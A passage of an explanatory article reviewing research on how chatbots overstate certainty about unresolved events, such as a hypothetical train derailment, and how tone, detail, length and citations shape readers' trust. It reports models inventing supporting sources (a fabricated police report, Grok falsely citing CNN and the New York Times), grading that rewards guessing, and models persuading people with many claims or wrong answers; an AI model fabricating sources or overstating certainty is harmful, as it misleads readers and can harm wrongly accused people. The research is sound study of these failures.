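The models did well on questions with no known answer, but the study's other results are mostly discouraging. Size made almost no difference to how well Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) abstained. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average, even as it improved accuracy on answerable questions. Some models' written reasoning contained doubt, but their final answers were definite. Allowing more reasoning generally made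 the problem worse.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) describes a similar gap. Reasoning models had internal signs that a problem was unsolvable, but their answers did not include this information.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested models on a set that included questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, and found that the more accurate models tended to abstain less often when they should have abstained. A good record on ordinary questions is therefore a poor guide to how a chatbot will handle an event it has no information about. A carefully written system prompt increased abstention, and newer models may do better.

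An abstention test also measures only part of what a reader needs. Because caveats count as abstaining, a reply that says "details are still emerging" and then discusses saboteurs for three paragraphs could pass.

### How an opinion becomes a fact

A model can also add certainty when it summarises documents that contain everything it needs. For *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 300 documents about the US legal fight over banning TikTok, nearly all news articles and legal papers. In July and August 2025, they put five questions, ranging from broad to very specific, to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from a user's own documents and cites them. They varied how many documents each tool received.

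Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one statement that the documents did not support. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. The tools often turned somebody's opinion into a plain statement, but they rarely invented names or numbers. They presented a senator's view of TikTok's dangers, given at a hearing, as undisputed fact, and repeated the worries of a person quoted in a news article without attributing them. Some answers kept a hedge such as "is seen as" but left out who held the view.

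ChatGPT also described a possible ban as American lawmakers' response to Chinese policy, a motive that its cited source did not mention. Asking why something happened encourages this kind of addition.

The study is small. One researcher judged all the answers, they covered a single subject, and there is no separate count of lost attributions. It shows how the change happens rather than how often. The same change could happen in three steps after the derailment. A local news site might report:

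> "I think somebody tampered with the track," a passenger told reporters. The police have not commented.

A summary could turn this into:

> The derailment is seen as the result of tampering with the track.

A shorter summary might then say:

> Somebody tampered with the track, causing the train to derail.

The second version still sounds cautious, but "is seen as" hides that the view belongs to one passenger, who was probably in no position to see the track. The third leaves out the passenger, the doubt and the police's silence. Somebody who checked it against the article would find the tampering, the track and the derailment, and would notice the problem only if they asked who had made the claim.

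Models sometimes add an official source to a claim instead of leaving out who made it. *CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models check Chinese news claims. One claim was that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. The police had investigated and found that no such crime had taken place, but a model replied that the story was "not a rumor", cited a police report and said that the local government had confirmed the number of victims.

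That case was extreme, but invented support was the most common fault the researchers found. They examined 22,000 explanations from 11 models and judged 4,891 to be flawed, and about 35% of those contained fabricated grounds for the conclusion. Grok made the same kind of error when it falsely cited CNN and the New York Times after the Kirk shooting.

### Grading that rewards guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes confident errors partly to how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that is unsure should always guess, as should a student taking an exam with those rules.

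Suppose a model has a 30% chance of guessing the right answer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none, guessing scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer loses a point instead, guessing scores 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 points on average, so "I don't know" becomes the better choice.

| Response | Average score with no penalty | Average score when an error costs 1 point |
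|---|---|---|
| Guess with a 30% chance of being right | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, proposes in his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that graders give one point for a correct answer, zero for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. The larger the penalty, the surer a model should be before it answers. With a one-point penalty, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold rises to 75% with a three-point penalty and 90% with a nine-point penalty.

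Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few special tests for false statements won't be enough, because developers compete on the many ordinary tests that reward guessing. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that indicates when it is uncertain and one that always guesses. The one that always guesses ranks higher on most leaderboards. The open-ended version of the BBC news test in the previous section also rewarded guessing.

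Some errors begin earlier, when a model learns patterns from its training text. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that a model at this stage tends to make mistakes about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The cause of a new derailment doesn't appear in the training text at all.

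The argument is theoretical and does not measure how much of today's overconfidence comes from grading. It is also a better explanation of why a model answers at all than of the answer's tone. On many tests, "probably Paris" and "Paris" would both earn the point, so grading would not reward dropping the "probably". OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), reports that GPT-5 produces significantly fewer hallucinations than earlier models but still produces some.

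### What human raters preferred

Human preferences are a better explanation for the tone. After a model has learned from text, developers commonly show people pairs of answers and ask which they prefer. They train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect of this process on models available in 2023, including GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Claude 2. Among the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 models, versions not trained on human preferences hedged more often than they used emphatic wording, while versions with that training did the opposite. When the researchers told models to show how certain they were, 47% of the emphatically worded answers were wrong.

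The researchers also had an open-source reward model score the openings of possible answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings such as "It's..." scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's..." scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86. This fits chatbots' usual plain tone.

The human ratings behind the reward model showed a preference against hedging that looks much weaker than the model's own penalty, although the two sets of figures use different scales. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, people picked hedged text 9% less often than plain text.

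Raters may have had good reasons for these choices, since an answer that names the right capital is less useful if it adds "I'm not sure, maybe." But a preference for certainty causes trouble when it carries over to questions that nobody can answer yet. Plain wording gives readers little warning that an answer is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on plain statements about as often as on emphatic ones.

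Training has changed since 2023, and its effects are now more mixed. Liu and colleagues found that an open model, Tulu 3, became slightly better over successive stages of training at matching its hedges to its confidence when asked to, with its score rising from 0.52 to 0.55. Kirichenko and colleagues studied the same family of models and found that later training improved abstention overall, but that the final stage, which rewards answers that a computer can check, reduced it. That reduction would follow from Kalai and colleagues' argument if the checker gives no credit for admitting doubt.

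Recent models can also give useful confidence figures when someone asks for them. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, each model gave a confidence figure with each answer. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the correct one had the higher figure about 94% to 96% of the time. So the models had information about their own reliability that a plain answer would have left out.

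With only eight or nine errors per model, those percentages are rough. The wording of the request also affected the results. When the researchers rephrased how they asked for confidence in the same answer, between 4% and 9% of the scores moved by at least 0.2. Meyer and colleagues caution that their test does not cover claims whose truth changes over time, which include much of what people ask about breaking news.

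### Habits copied from finished accounts

A model also learns how certain to sound from its training texts. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) examined this by training a small model only on Classical Chinese, the literary language of imperial China. It had no later training on human preferences, so any hedges it produced had to come from the texts.

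The model could distinguish real history from invented history in one sense. Descriptions of 92 fabricated events were, on average, 2.39 times as unexpected to the model as descriptions of 92 real ones. Its wording did not reflect this difference. It used phrases of doubt in 8.3% of its responses to familiar kinds of question but only 3.5% of its responses to unfamiliar ones, where a reader would want more doubt.

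The explanation is probably court etiquette. Officials in the old texts often say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed and confident answer, and the model apparently learned the phrase as a polite opening for familiar discussions. The researchers call the difference between the two rates suggestive because all the measurements came from a single training run. None of the eight models they tested, in Classical Chinese, English and Japanese, expressed more doubt when it had less information.

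Modern chatbots learn from news reports and encyclopedias. An encyclopedia article about a derailment usually takes its final form after the inquiry, when "a broken rail caused the derailment" is an established fact. A chatbot that copies this style two hours after an accident will sound as though the inquiry has finished. It can also copy "reportedly" as a convention of breaking news, without checking whether anybody reported the claim. Chen and colleagues did not compare news and encyclopedia writing, and their models were far smaller than commercial ones, so this part of the explanation remains an inference.

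### What a fair test would need

To find out whether a chatbot overstates what is known about an unresolved event, researchers would have to compare its answer with the evidence available at the time. They could give the chatbot only documents published before a set hour and grade its answer against what had been established by then. They would need to allow "Not established at this time" as a correct answer.

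The test would also have to penalise needless refusal, or a model could get full marks by always saying nobody knows. One way is to ask the same question again with later documents. In the table's hypothetical example, investigators eventually find a loosened rail but cannot identify who loosened it.

| Documents supplied | Right answer to "Why did the train derail?" | Overstatement | Needless refusal |
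|---|---|---|---|
| First two hours | Not established; passengers were hurt; posts allege sabotage | "Someone sabotaged the track" | "I can't discuss this accident" |
| First six months, including the final report | Someone loosened a rail; culprit not established | "A former employee loosened the rail" | "The cause has not been established" |

Excessive caution already counts as a fault in some existing tests. In Guo and colleagues' study, about 9% of the flawed explanations were too restrained to be useful. The concern isn't minor, since models often chose "Unknown" in the logic puzzles described earlier, even though every puzzle had an answer.

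Testing a model with dated evidence is harder, because the outcome may be in the model's training data. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, come close to solving this. They took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, and paired them with news items to make 1,613 test cases. One question on the site asks whether the US Senate will weaken or abolish the filibuster before January 2029. Each model estimated the probability as of the day the question appeared, then again as of the day of the news item, with the news included.

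The researchers compared each change in the model's estimate with the change in the human forecasters' combined estimate over the same period. They did not use the eventual outcome, because that would penalise a model for reasonable uncertainty.

The best model changed its forecast in the same direction as the forecasters, or left it unchanged when they did, in only 35% of cases. When the researchers asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best model matched the forecasters 49% of the time. Its score fell to 44% when it received the whole series of news items instead of just the latest. That is a discouraging sign for an event like the derailment, where reports accumulate quickly.

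The models were small, with no more than 8 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about current commercial chatbots. The questions also concerned future events, whereas the train has already derailed and only the cause is unknown. Researchers could still adapt the method by having a panel of railway investigators estimate the chance of sabotage from the two-hour evidence, then comparing a chatbot's answer with theirs.

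Researchers could instead wait for the outcome, provided that they score many events. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Lower is better. If a model states a probability *p* when the evidence supports *q*, its expected score is:

> q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part reflects uncertainty that nobody can yet remove. The second is the cost of departing from the evidence, in either direction.

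Suppose the police find a cut fence beside the line a few hours later, which raises the supported chance of sabotage to 30% (*q* = 0.3). The table compares three possible answers.

| Stated chance of sabotage | Score if it was sabotage | Score if it was not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

The answer that follows the evidence has the best expected score, and ruling out sabotage entirely does worse than admitting the possibility. But if investigators find a saboteur, the overconfident 80% scores far better than the justified 30%. Yuan and colleagues' objection to using outcomes therefore holds for a single event but not over many, because the lucky guesses no longer make up for the unlucky ones.

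Chatbots seldom state a percentage, so graders would first have to convert an answer's wording into one. They could ask readers what probability the answer conveys, which is similar to how Yona and colleagues define decisiveness.

The value of *q* is harder to determine. The train either was or wasn't sabotaged, and neither result would show that 30% was wrong. Researchers would have to collect many events with similarly strong early evidence and see whether the suspected cause proved correct in about 30% of them. Ten events would be too few, since anything from one to five confirmed cases would be unsurprising if 30% were right. Even with 100, the count could easily fall between 21 and 39.

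Derailments with a cut fence nearby are rare, so the collection would have to include fires, crashes and power cuts, and someone would have to decide which were comparable. Companies may also have replaced the chatbots under test by the time the inquiries finish. An expert panel could estimate *q* on the day, but the chatbots' answers would then be graded against any mistakes the panel made.

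## How tone, detail and length change what readers believe

An overstated answer does harm only if readers believe it. To measure whether they do, researchers ask people how sure they are of a claim, show them an AI answer and ask again. Some have varied the tone of the answer, and others its detail, length or links. Nearly all of these studies used either questions with known answers or political opinions, which have no correct answer, so their results don't apply directly to unresolved events, such as a train derailment two hours ago.

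### Measuring a change of belief

Wu and colleagues ran the most direct test of tone. Their 304 American participants each judged 24 claims, half factual and half opinions from an online debating forum. They rated each claim before and after reading an AI answer, using a slider from 0% (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100% (certainly true, or complete agreement).

Each answer was hedged, plain or emphatic, and had either little detail (one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic) or a lot (at least two of each). The language model did not hedge by default, so the researchers gave it no instruction about tone for the plain versions. They then had it add hedges, or emphatic phrases such as "undoubtedly", while keeping the content the same.

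To analyse the results, they subtracted 50 from each slider position. A belief *x* then runs from −50 to 50, and its sign shows which side the participant is on. The AI's position, *a*, is 1 if the answer supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. The two main measures are:

> belief switch = 1 if *x*(before) × *x*(after) is negative, and 0 otherwise
>
> belief shift = *a* × (*x*(after) − *x*(before))

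A switch means the participant changed sides. The shift is the number of points the participant moved toward the AI's position, and it is negative if they moved away.

Suppose three readers rate the claim "Somebody sabotaged the train" before and after seeing an answer that supports it, so *a* = 1. The first reader moves from 30% to 65%, or from −20 to 15 relative to 50%. The shift is 1 × (15 − (−20)) = 35. This reader has also switched, because −20 × 15 is negative.

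| Reader | Before | After | Belief shift | Belief switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 65% | 35 | Yes |
| Second | 60% | 95% | 35 | No |
| Third | 10% | 45% | 35 | No |

The second reader never changes sides but goes from mild suspicion to near-certainty. If the evidence supports only a 10% chance of sabotage, as in the earlier example, this reader ends up furthest from that figure. A study that counted only readers who switched sides would miss the change.

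Such strengthening was common in the experiment. In 28.7% of cases, participants already agreed with the answer and became surer, while in 21.0% they switched to its side. In 9.0% they still disagreed but less strongly, in 22.1% their views did not change, and in the remaining 19.3% they moved away from the AI's position. Misreading explains some of these moves away. Participants mistook which side the answer was on in about one case in ten, and in three-quarters of those cases they moved away from its actual position.

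### The most persuasive tone

Plain answers moved people about 50% farther than hedged ones. The last column of the table shows how many of the roughly 2,430 answers in each tone moved people away from the AI's position.

| Tone | Mean belief shift | Influence reported by participants (0–100) | Moves away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 | 56.7 | 553 |
| Plain | 15.6 | 63.1 | 429 |
| Emphatic | 13.2 | 61.9 | 425 |

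Plain answers also produced more switches than hedged ones, but emphatic answers did not reliably do so. Wu and colleagues did not report a test of plain answers against emphatic ones, so the evidence that hedged answers persuaded least is stronger than the evidence that plain answers persuaded more than emphatic ones. Words such as "undoubtedly" may have made some people wary, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

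The result matters because chatbots usually write in a plain tone, so they can be persuasive without being instructed to. A reader who watches for overblown language would find nothing suspicious in the confident list of causes for the derailment.

In Wu and colleagues' study, weak beliefs shifted more than strong ones in every condition, and tone made a bigger difference to them. A belief counted as weak if participants first set the slider within 25 points of the middle. Most people have only a weak opinion about an accident they have just heard of, so they may be especially open to the first explanation they read.

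More detail increased switches and shifts. In the researchers' statistical model, more detail added about 3.7 points to the shift for hedged answers. They found no reliable sign that the effect of detail depended on tone.

In the fact-checking half of the experiment, the AI was always right, although participants did not know this. Participants who shifted toward its position therefore got closer to the truth, and the share of correct judgments rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. Much of the apparent susceptibility was people learning facts. The average shift was larger for factual claims (15.4) than for opinions (10.9), where the AI took each side equally often.

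The participants may also have been more receptive to AI than the public. About 94% reported at least moderate trust in it. The researchers also excluded 10 people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. The AI was always right, so some of those people may have scored low because they resisted it.

### What readers think the model knows

A study can test whether people recognise wrong facts only if it shows them some. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used answers that were often wrong. Across its main experiments, 301 participants read academic multiple-choice problems or trivia questions, with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about,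 so the models got only 50% to 63% right.

The researchers compared these estimates with each model's internal confidence, a probability they extracted from the model but did not show to participants. They found two gaps.

The *calibration gap* is the difference in calibration between a model's confidence and its readers' confidence. When readers saw the models' usual explanations, their calibration was much worse than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers trusted the answers too much.

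The *discrimination gap* is the difference between the model's and its readers' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC measures this ability as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Questions | Model's AUC | Readers' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
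| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Given one right and one wrong answer, the models would rank the right one higher about three times in four, and readers would do so about three times in five. The explanations gave readers little of the models' internal information about their own reliability. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not reliably better at judging the multiple-choice answers.

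These models are old, and the newer ones in Meyer and colleagues' trivia test were far better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. If chatbots' wording still doesn't show how likely each answer is to be right, the discrimination gap could be wider today, but Meyer and colleagues did not test readers.

### Matching the wording to the confidence

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues tested whether better wording could narrow the gaps. The explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure" or a similar phrase, and readers' confidence rose with each level of certainty.

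The researchers used these ratings to simulate a chatbot that chooses its wording based on its internal confidence. It uses "not sure" at or below a lower cut-off, "sure" above an upper cut-off, and "somewhat sure" in between. No participant used such a chatbot. The researchers kept only the ratings in which the wording a participant saw happened to match what this rule would have chosen.

Under the rule, readers' confidence followed the models' accuracy more closely, and both gaps narrowed for all three models. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, the model was usually wrong (39% correct), but their own answers were right even less often (33%).

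That failure would matter less after the derailment, because a reader would only need to recognise that the answer is doubtful, without naming a better cause than sabotage. A much-repeated rumour is a harder problem, because it can raise the model's internal confidence, and under the rule the model would then say "I am sure". Different kinds of hedge also affect readers differently, as the next section explains.

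### Length and the number of claims

Steyvers and colleagues also varied length. Their long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and their short ones 24 to 34. A third version had about nine words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Readers were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare answers, and most confident in answers with long ones. The extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Readers' AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, a difference too small to matter.

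An answer about the derailment could easily be lengthened with an accurate paragraph on how rails crack in cold weather that gives no evidence of whether this rail cracked. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants compared two answers to the same question, one of which was objectively better. Many trusted the worse one more when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on.

Political persuasion experiments suggest that the number of factual claims matters more than the number of words. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed a political issue with a model told to change their minds. Of the eight persuasion strategies compared, the most effective was to offer plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points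 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

The same strategy made the most persuasive models less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims did not seem more persuasive than true ones. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. More likely, a model that produces more claims also gets more of them wrong.

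A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters, and found the AI more persuasive. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

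With shorter replies, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of a partner's claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to whether they felt the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Because the experiment both shortened the AI's replies and slowed them down, it can't show how much each change contributed.

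The AI also used fewer emphatic words and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, which fits the usual plain tone. Adjusting for this difference did not reduce the AI's advantage, so tone probably does not explain why it beat the debaters. This doesn't conflict with the findings of Wu and colleagues, who changed an answer's tone without changing its content.

The models in both persuasion studies had instructions to persuade, but a chatbot explaining a derailment normally has none. They also held conversations, which the 2025 study found to be 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message. People who use chatbots for news often ask follow-up questions, so someone who asks four questions about the derailment could read many more claims than the first answer contained. A list of causes also adds claims, and a later section covers its other effects.

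### Citations as a shortcut to trust

Links could help readers spot a weak answer, but only if readers follow them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 participants ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate how much they trusted each answer. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw search results relevant to the answer, while others saw citations from an earlier participant's unrelated question.

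Citations increased trust even when they were random, though relevant ones increased it more. Five citations didn't increase trust more than one did. Participants could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over it, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). Those who looked tended to trust the answer less. They may have looked because they were already suspicious, so this doesn't show that checking reduces trust.

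Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found a similar effect among 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. They showed participants text from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control and inflation, with or without links. Links raised trust and made people more willing to share the text. Invalid links, including broken and invented ones, had as much effect as valid ones.

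Participants in that experiment trusted the same text slightly less when the researchers presented it as AI-generated than when it looked like ordinary search results. Links reliably increased trust on only three of the nine subjects: inflation, police oversight, and whether AI will replace jobs. *Trust Me on This* also found that naming sources raised trust on factual and technical questions, but that participants largely ignored sources on subjective ones. "Why did the train derail?" is a factual question, so links might well increase trust in an answer to it.

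CJR describes Northwestern University research in which 20 people who use AI for news explained how they judge its answers. As a shortcut, some scanned the citations for outlets such as CNN or the New York Times, often without clicking on them. One called this "a transitive property", meaning that trust in CNN carried over to the AI.

This reasoning fails if the outlet never reported the claim, as when Grok falsely said that CNN and the New York Times had identified Charlie Kirk's killer. It can also fail when the link is genuine but the report supports only part of what the chatbot said. For example, a chatbot might follow a sentence about sabotage with a link to a news report that confirms only the derailment and the injuries. A reader who recognised the outlet but did not click would think the outlet had confirmed the sabotage too.

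### How often people question an answer

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed two public collections of chatbot conversations and found 368,644 cases in which an answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's next message engaged with it. In 28.7% of these cases, the user asked for support, asked whether the answer was right, or disputed it.

That figure is higher than the 9.8% in the citation experiment, but the two measure different things. Biswas and Lin could see only what people typed, so someone who clicked a link or searched elsewhere and then continued the conversation would count as accepting the answer. The analysis also leaves out answers that received no reply, so it would miss a person who asked why the train derailed, read the explanation and closed the window.

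Users questioned answers much more in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users responded to about 70% or more of the answers with questions or objections. They were only slightly more likely to check an answer if it contained expressions of uncertainty.

About 32% of the answers appealed to an outside authority, such as "research" or "experts", but only 1.3% included a written web address that readers could check. The software that detected these appeals was often wrong, and the true share of answers with them may be nearer 21%. Some links may also have been lost when the conversations were saved. Even so, a reader who sees "according to investigators" with no link has to search for the statement, and after a derailment, investigators may not have made one.

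### From known answers to open questions

Participants in these experiments often did not know the answers, although the researchers did. A reader with no inside knowledge is in much the same position with a hard trivia question as with the cause of a new derailment, with little to go on except the answer itself. This is the best reason to expect the effects of tone, length and links to carry over to unresolved events. Weak starting beliefs would make readers even more susceptible.

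In another experiment, as with unresolved events, participants did not find out whether the AI had been right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 128 students discuss five questions, mostly about physics and probability, with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth it always disagreed with the student.

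The model's record made almost no difference to whether students adopted its answer. On the fifth question, they adopted it 90% of the time if the model had always been right before and 89% if it had always been wrong. In a separate experiment where students learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 95% and 61%.

Those rates are unusually high because the fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about, and the researchers' method implies that just under 40% would have switched by chance. In a further experiment, the last question was the one on which the student had given their most confident correct answer. Without feedback, the model still talked 38% of students out of the right answer after a perfect record and 48% after a very poor one, a difference that could be chance. Across that experiment, the model succeeded in 42% of conversations, compared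 with 17% for a one-line hint that named an answer.

Like the students without feedback, people who ask about breaking news usually don't find out whether the answer was right. The inquiry may take months, and by then few of them will remember what the chatbot told them. They could ask about a dozen accidents without learning that its early explanations are unreliable. They might even trust it more because it does well on questions they can check.

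Knowing something about the subject gave the students some defence against false answers. On the first question, which they had answered confidently, the model persuaded them 84% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 57% when it argued for a false one. After the derailment, a reader may know that sabotage is rare, but nobody has an established fact that would show a false explanation to be wrong.

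The sizes of these effects are much less likely to carry over. Participants in a trivia experiment can assume that a correct answer exists and that a computer might know it. Someone reading about an accident two hours old may realise that investigators have barely started and discount the chatbot's answer. Rumours, photographs and other people's opinions can also influence what that reader believes. None of these experiments shows how readers weigh a chatbot's explanation in those conditions.

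When the AI was always right, hedging was a drawback because it slowed people's movement toward the truth. But if a chatbot supports the sabotage rumour without any new evidence, readers have no reason to change their beliefs, so the same five-point difference between plain and hedged answers would be a benefit.

Wu and colleagues' measures would also need to change. Participants could not leave the slider at 50%, so those with no idea had to take a side, and a move from 49% to 51% counted as a switch. The AI's position had to be for or against the claim, but the sorted answer is neither, since it says that nobody has established the cause.

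An experiment on an unresolved event could instead measure how far each belief is from the probability that the evidence supports, before and after the answer:

> change in error = |after − supported| − |before − supported|

A negative score means that the reader has moved closer to the evidence, and a positive score means that the reader has moved further away. With the invented 10% chance of sabotage, a reader who goes from 60% to 95% scores |95 − 10| − |60 − 10| = 35. A reader who drops from 95% to 40% after the sorted answer scores 30 − 85 = −55. Someone who starts out certain that the rumour is false and moves from 0% to 10% also gets a negative score, −10. A panel of investigators would have to estimate the supported figure, with the difficulties already described.

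Researchers running such an experiment should also question participants again later. In the 2026 persuasion study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points in a follow-up five to ten months later. Many premature conclusions about a derailment might also fade before the final report, but they can do harm long before then, for example to someone wrongly accused.

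## When expressions of uncertainty work and when they fail

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, hedged answers moved readers about a third less than plain ones, but the experiment grouped all hedges together. "Sabotage is possible", "there is a 10% chance of sabotage" and "I can't tell whether it was sabotage" all signal uncertainty, and a reader could draw a different conclusion from each. Hedges made people more careful in some studies, but in another, a chatbot's expressions of uncertainty seem to have made false news more believable.

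### Ways to express uncertainty

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) reviews research on things that people do not know but could, at least in principle, find out. It gives the example of a tossed coin that has landed but is still covered. Anyone who hasn't looked should still give heads a probability of one half. The cause of the derailment is likewise already fixed, and only people's knowledge of it is incomplete.

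The review lists nine forms of expression, from the most precise to the least. The examples in the table are invented.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Full set of probabilities | "Broken rail 45%, excessive speed 25%, sabotage 10%, some other cause 20%" |
| Summary of the probabilities | "About 30 people are hurt (95% confidence interval 24 to 36)" |
| Range or rounded figure | "Between 20 and 40 people are hurt" |
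| Category with a fixed meaning | "Sabotage is unlikely", on a scale that defines "unlikely" as a chance below one in three |
| Qualifying words | "It was probably a broken rail" |
| List of possibilities | "It was a broken rail, excessive speed or sabotage" |
| Statement that uncertainty exists | "The cause is not yet clear" |
| No mention of uncertainty | "A broken rail caused the derailment" |
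| Denial of uncertainty | "There is no doubt that a broken rail caused the derailment" |

The last two rows correspond to plain and emphatic tone. Two hours after the accident, nobody has the data for the first row, and the next two rows suit an injury count better than a cause. That leaves mostly the vaguer forms for an honest answer about the cause.

Van der Bles and colleagues also separate doubt about a claim from doubt about the evidence for it. In a criminal trial, the probability that the suspect is guilty is different from the credibility of a witness. After the derailment, "sabotage is possible" expresses doubt about the claim, while "the only source is a set of anonymous posts" describes the evidence. A single label can blur the two. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans", because the evidence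 of a link to cancer is equally strong for both. The label has confused people because it doesn't show how large either risk is.

Expressions of doubt can also disappear before an expert's assessment reaches the public. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion, investigators found no active weapons. An official inquiry, the Butler Review, concluded that nobody had deliberately distorted the intelligence, but that the public version had dropped warnings from the original assessments or failed to make them clear. A chatbot's summary of news reports can also lose warnings without anyone intending to mislead.

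### How likely is "likely"?

Even when a hedge remains, readers may disagree about what it means. According to research reviewed by van der Bles and colleagues, one person may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%. Readers' interpretations also depend on context, including how common they think the event is.

The best evidence comes from studies of how people read the probability terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gives each term a fixed meaning. The panel uses "very likely" for a chance of at least 90%, but the typical reader in one experiment took it to mean about 65% to 75%. A later study in 24 countries and 17 languages found that people generally underestimated the high probabilities and overestimated the low ones.

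That kind of misreading would make a rumour seem more plausible. Suppose investigators say that a broken rail "very likely" caused the derailment and mean 90%, but a reader takes them to mean 70%. The reader then sees a 30% chance of some other cause, such as the rumoured sabotage, when the investigators meant 10%.

Words for low probabilities can also mislead readers. Researchers showed people a chart of laptop battery lives that ranged from 2.5 to 4.5 hours and asked for an "improbable" figure. People tended to pick five or six hours, which had never occurred, over values that had occurred in 10% of cases. Someone who reads that sabotage is "improbable" may conclude that it never happens.

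Small differences in wording also affect how often people rely on AI answers. Zhou and colleagues found that people relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm quite sure it's".

Printing a number next to the word brings readers much closer to the intended meaning. However, the IPCC's numbers come from panels of experts who use a shared scale, and nobody has a comparable figure for the cause of a new accident. A single number can also hide disagreement. Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, some American intelligence officers put the chance that he was in the compound at 30% or 40%, and others at 80% or 90%. Barack Obama recalled telling them, "this is basically 50–50".

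### "I'm not sure" and "it's not clear"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared hedges about the speaker with hedges about the state of knowledge. In September 2023, 404 Americans each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw an answer to each question from a fictional search engine called "AI system A". Its answers were lightly edited replies from Microsoft's Copilot, and half were wrong.

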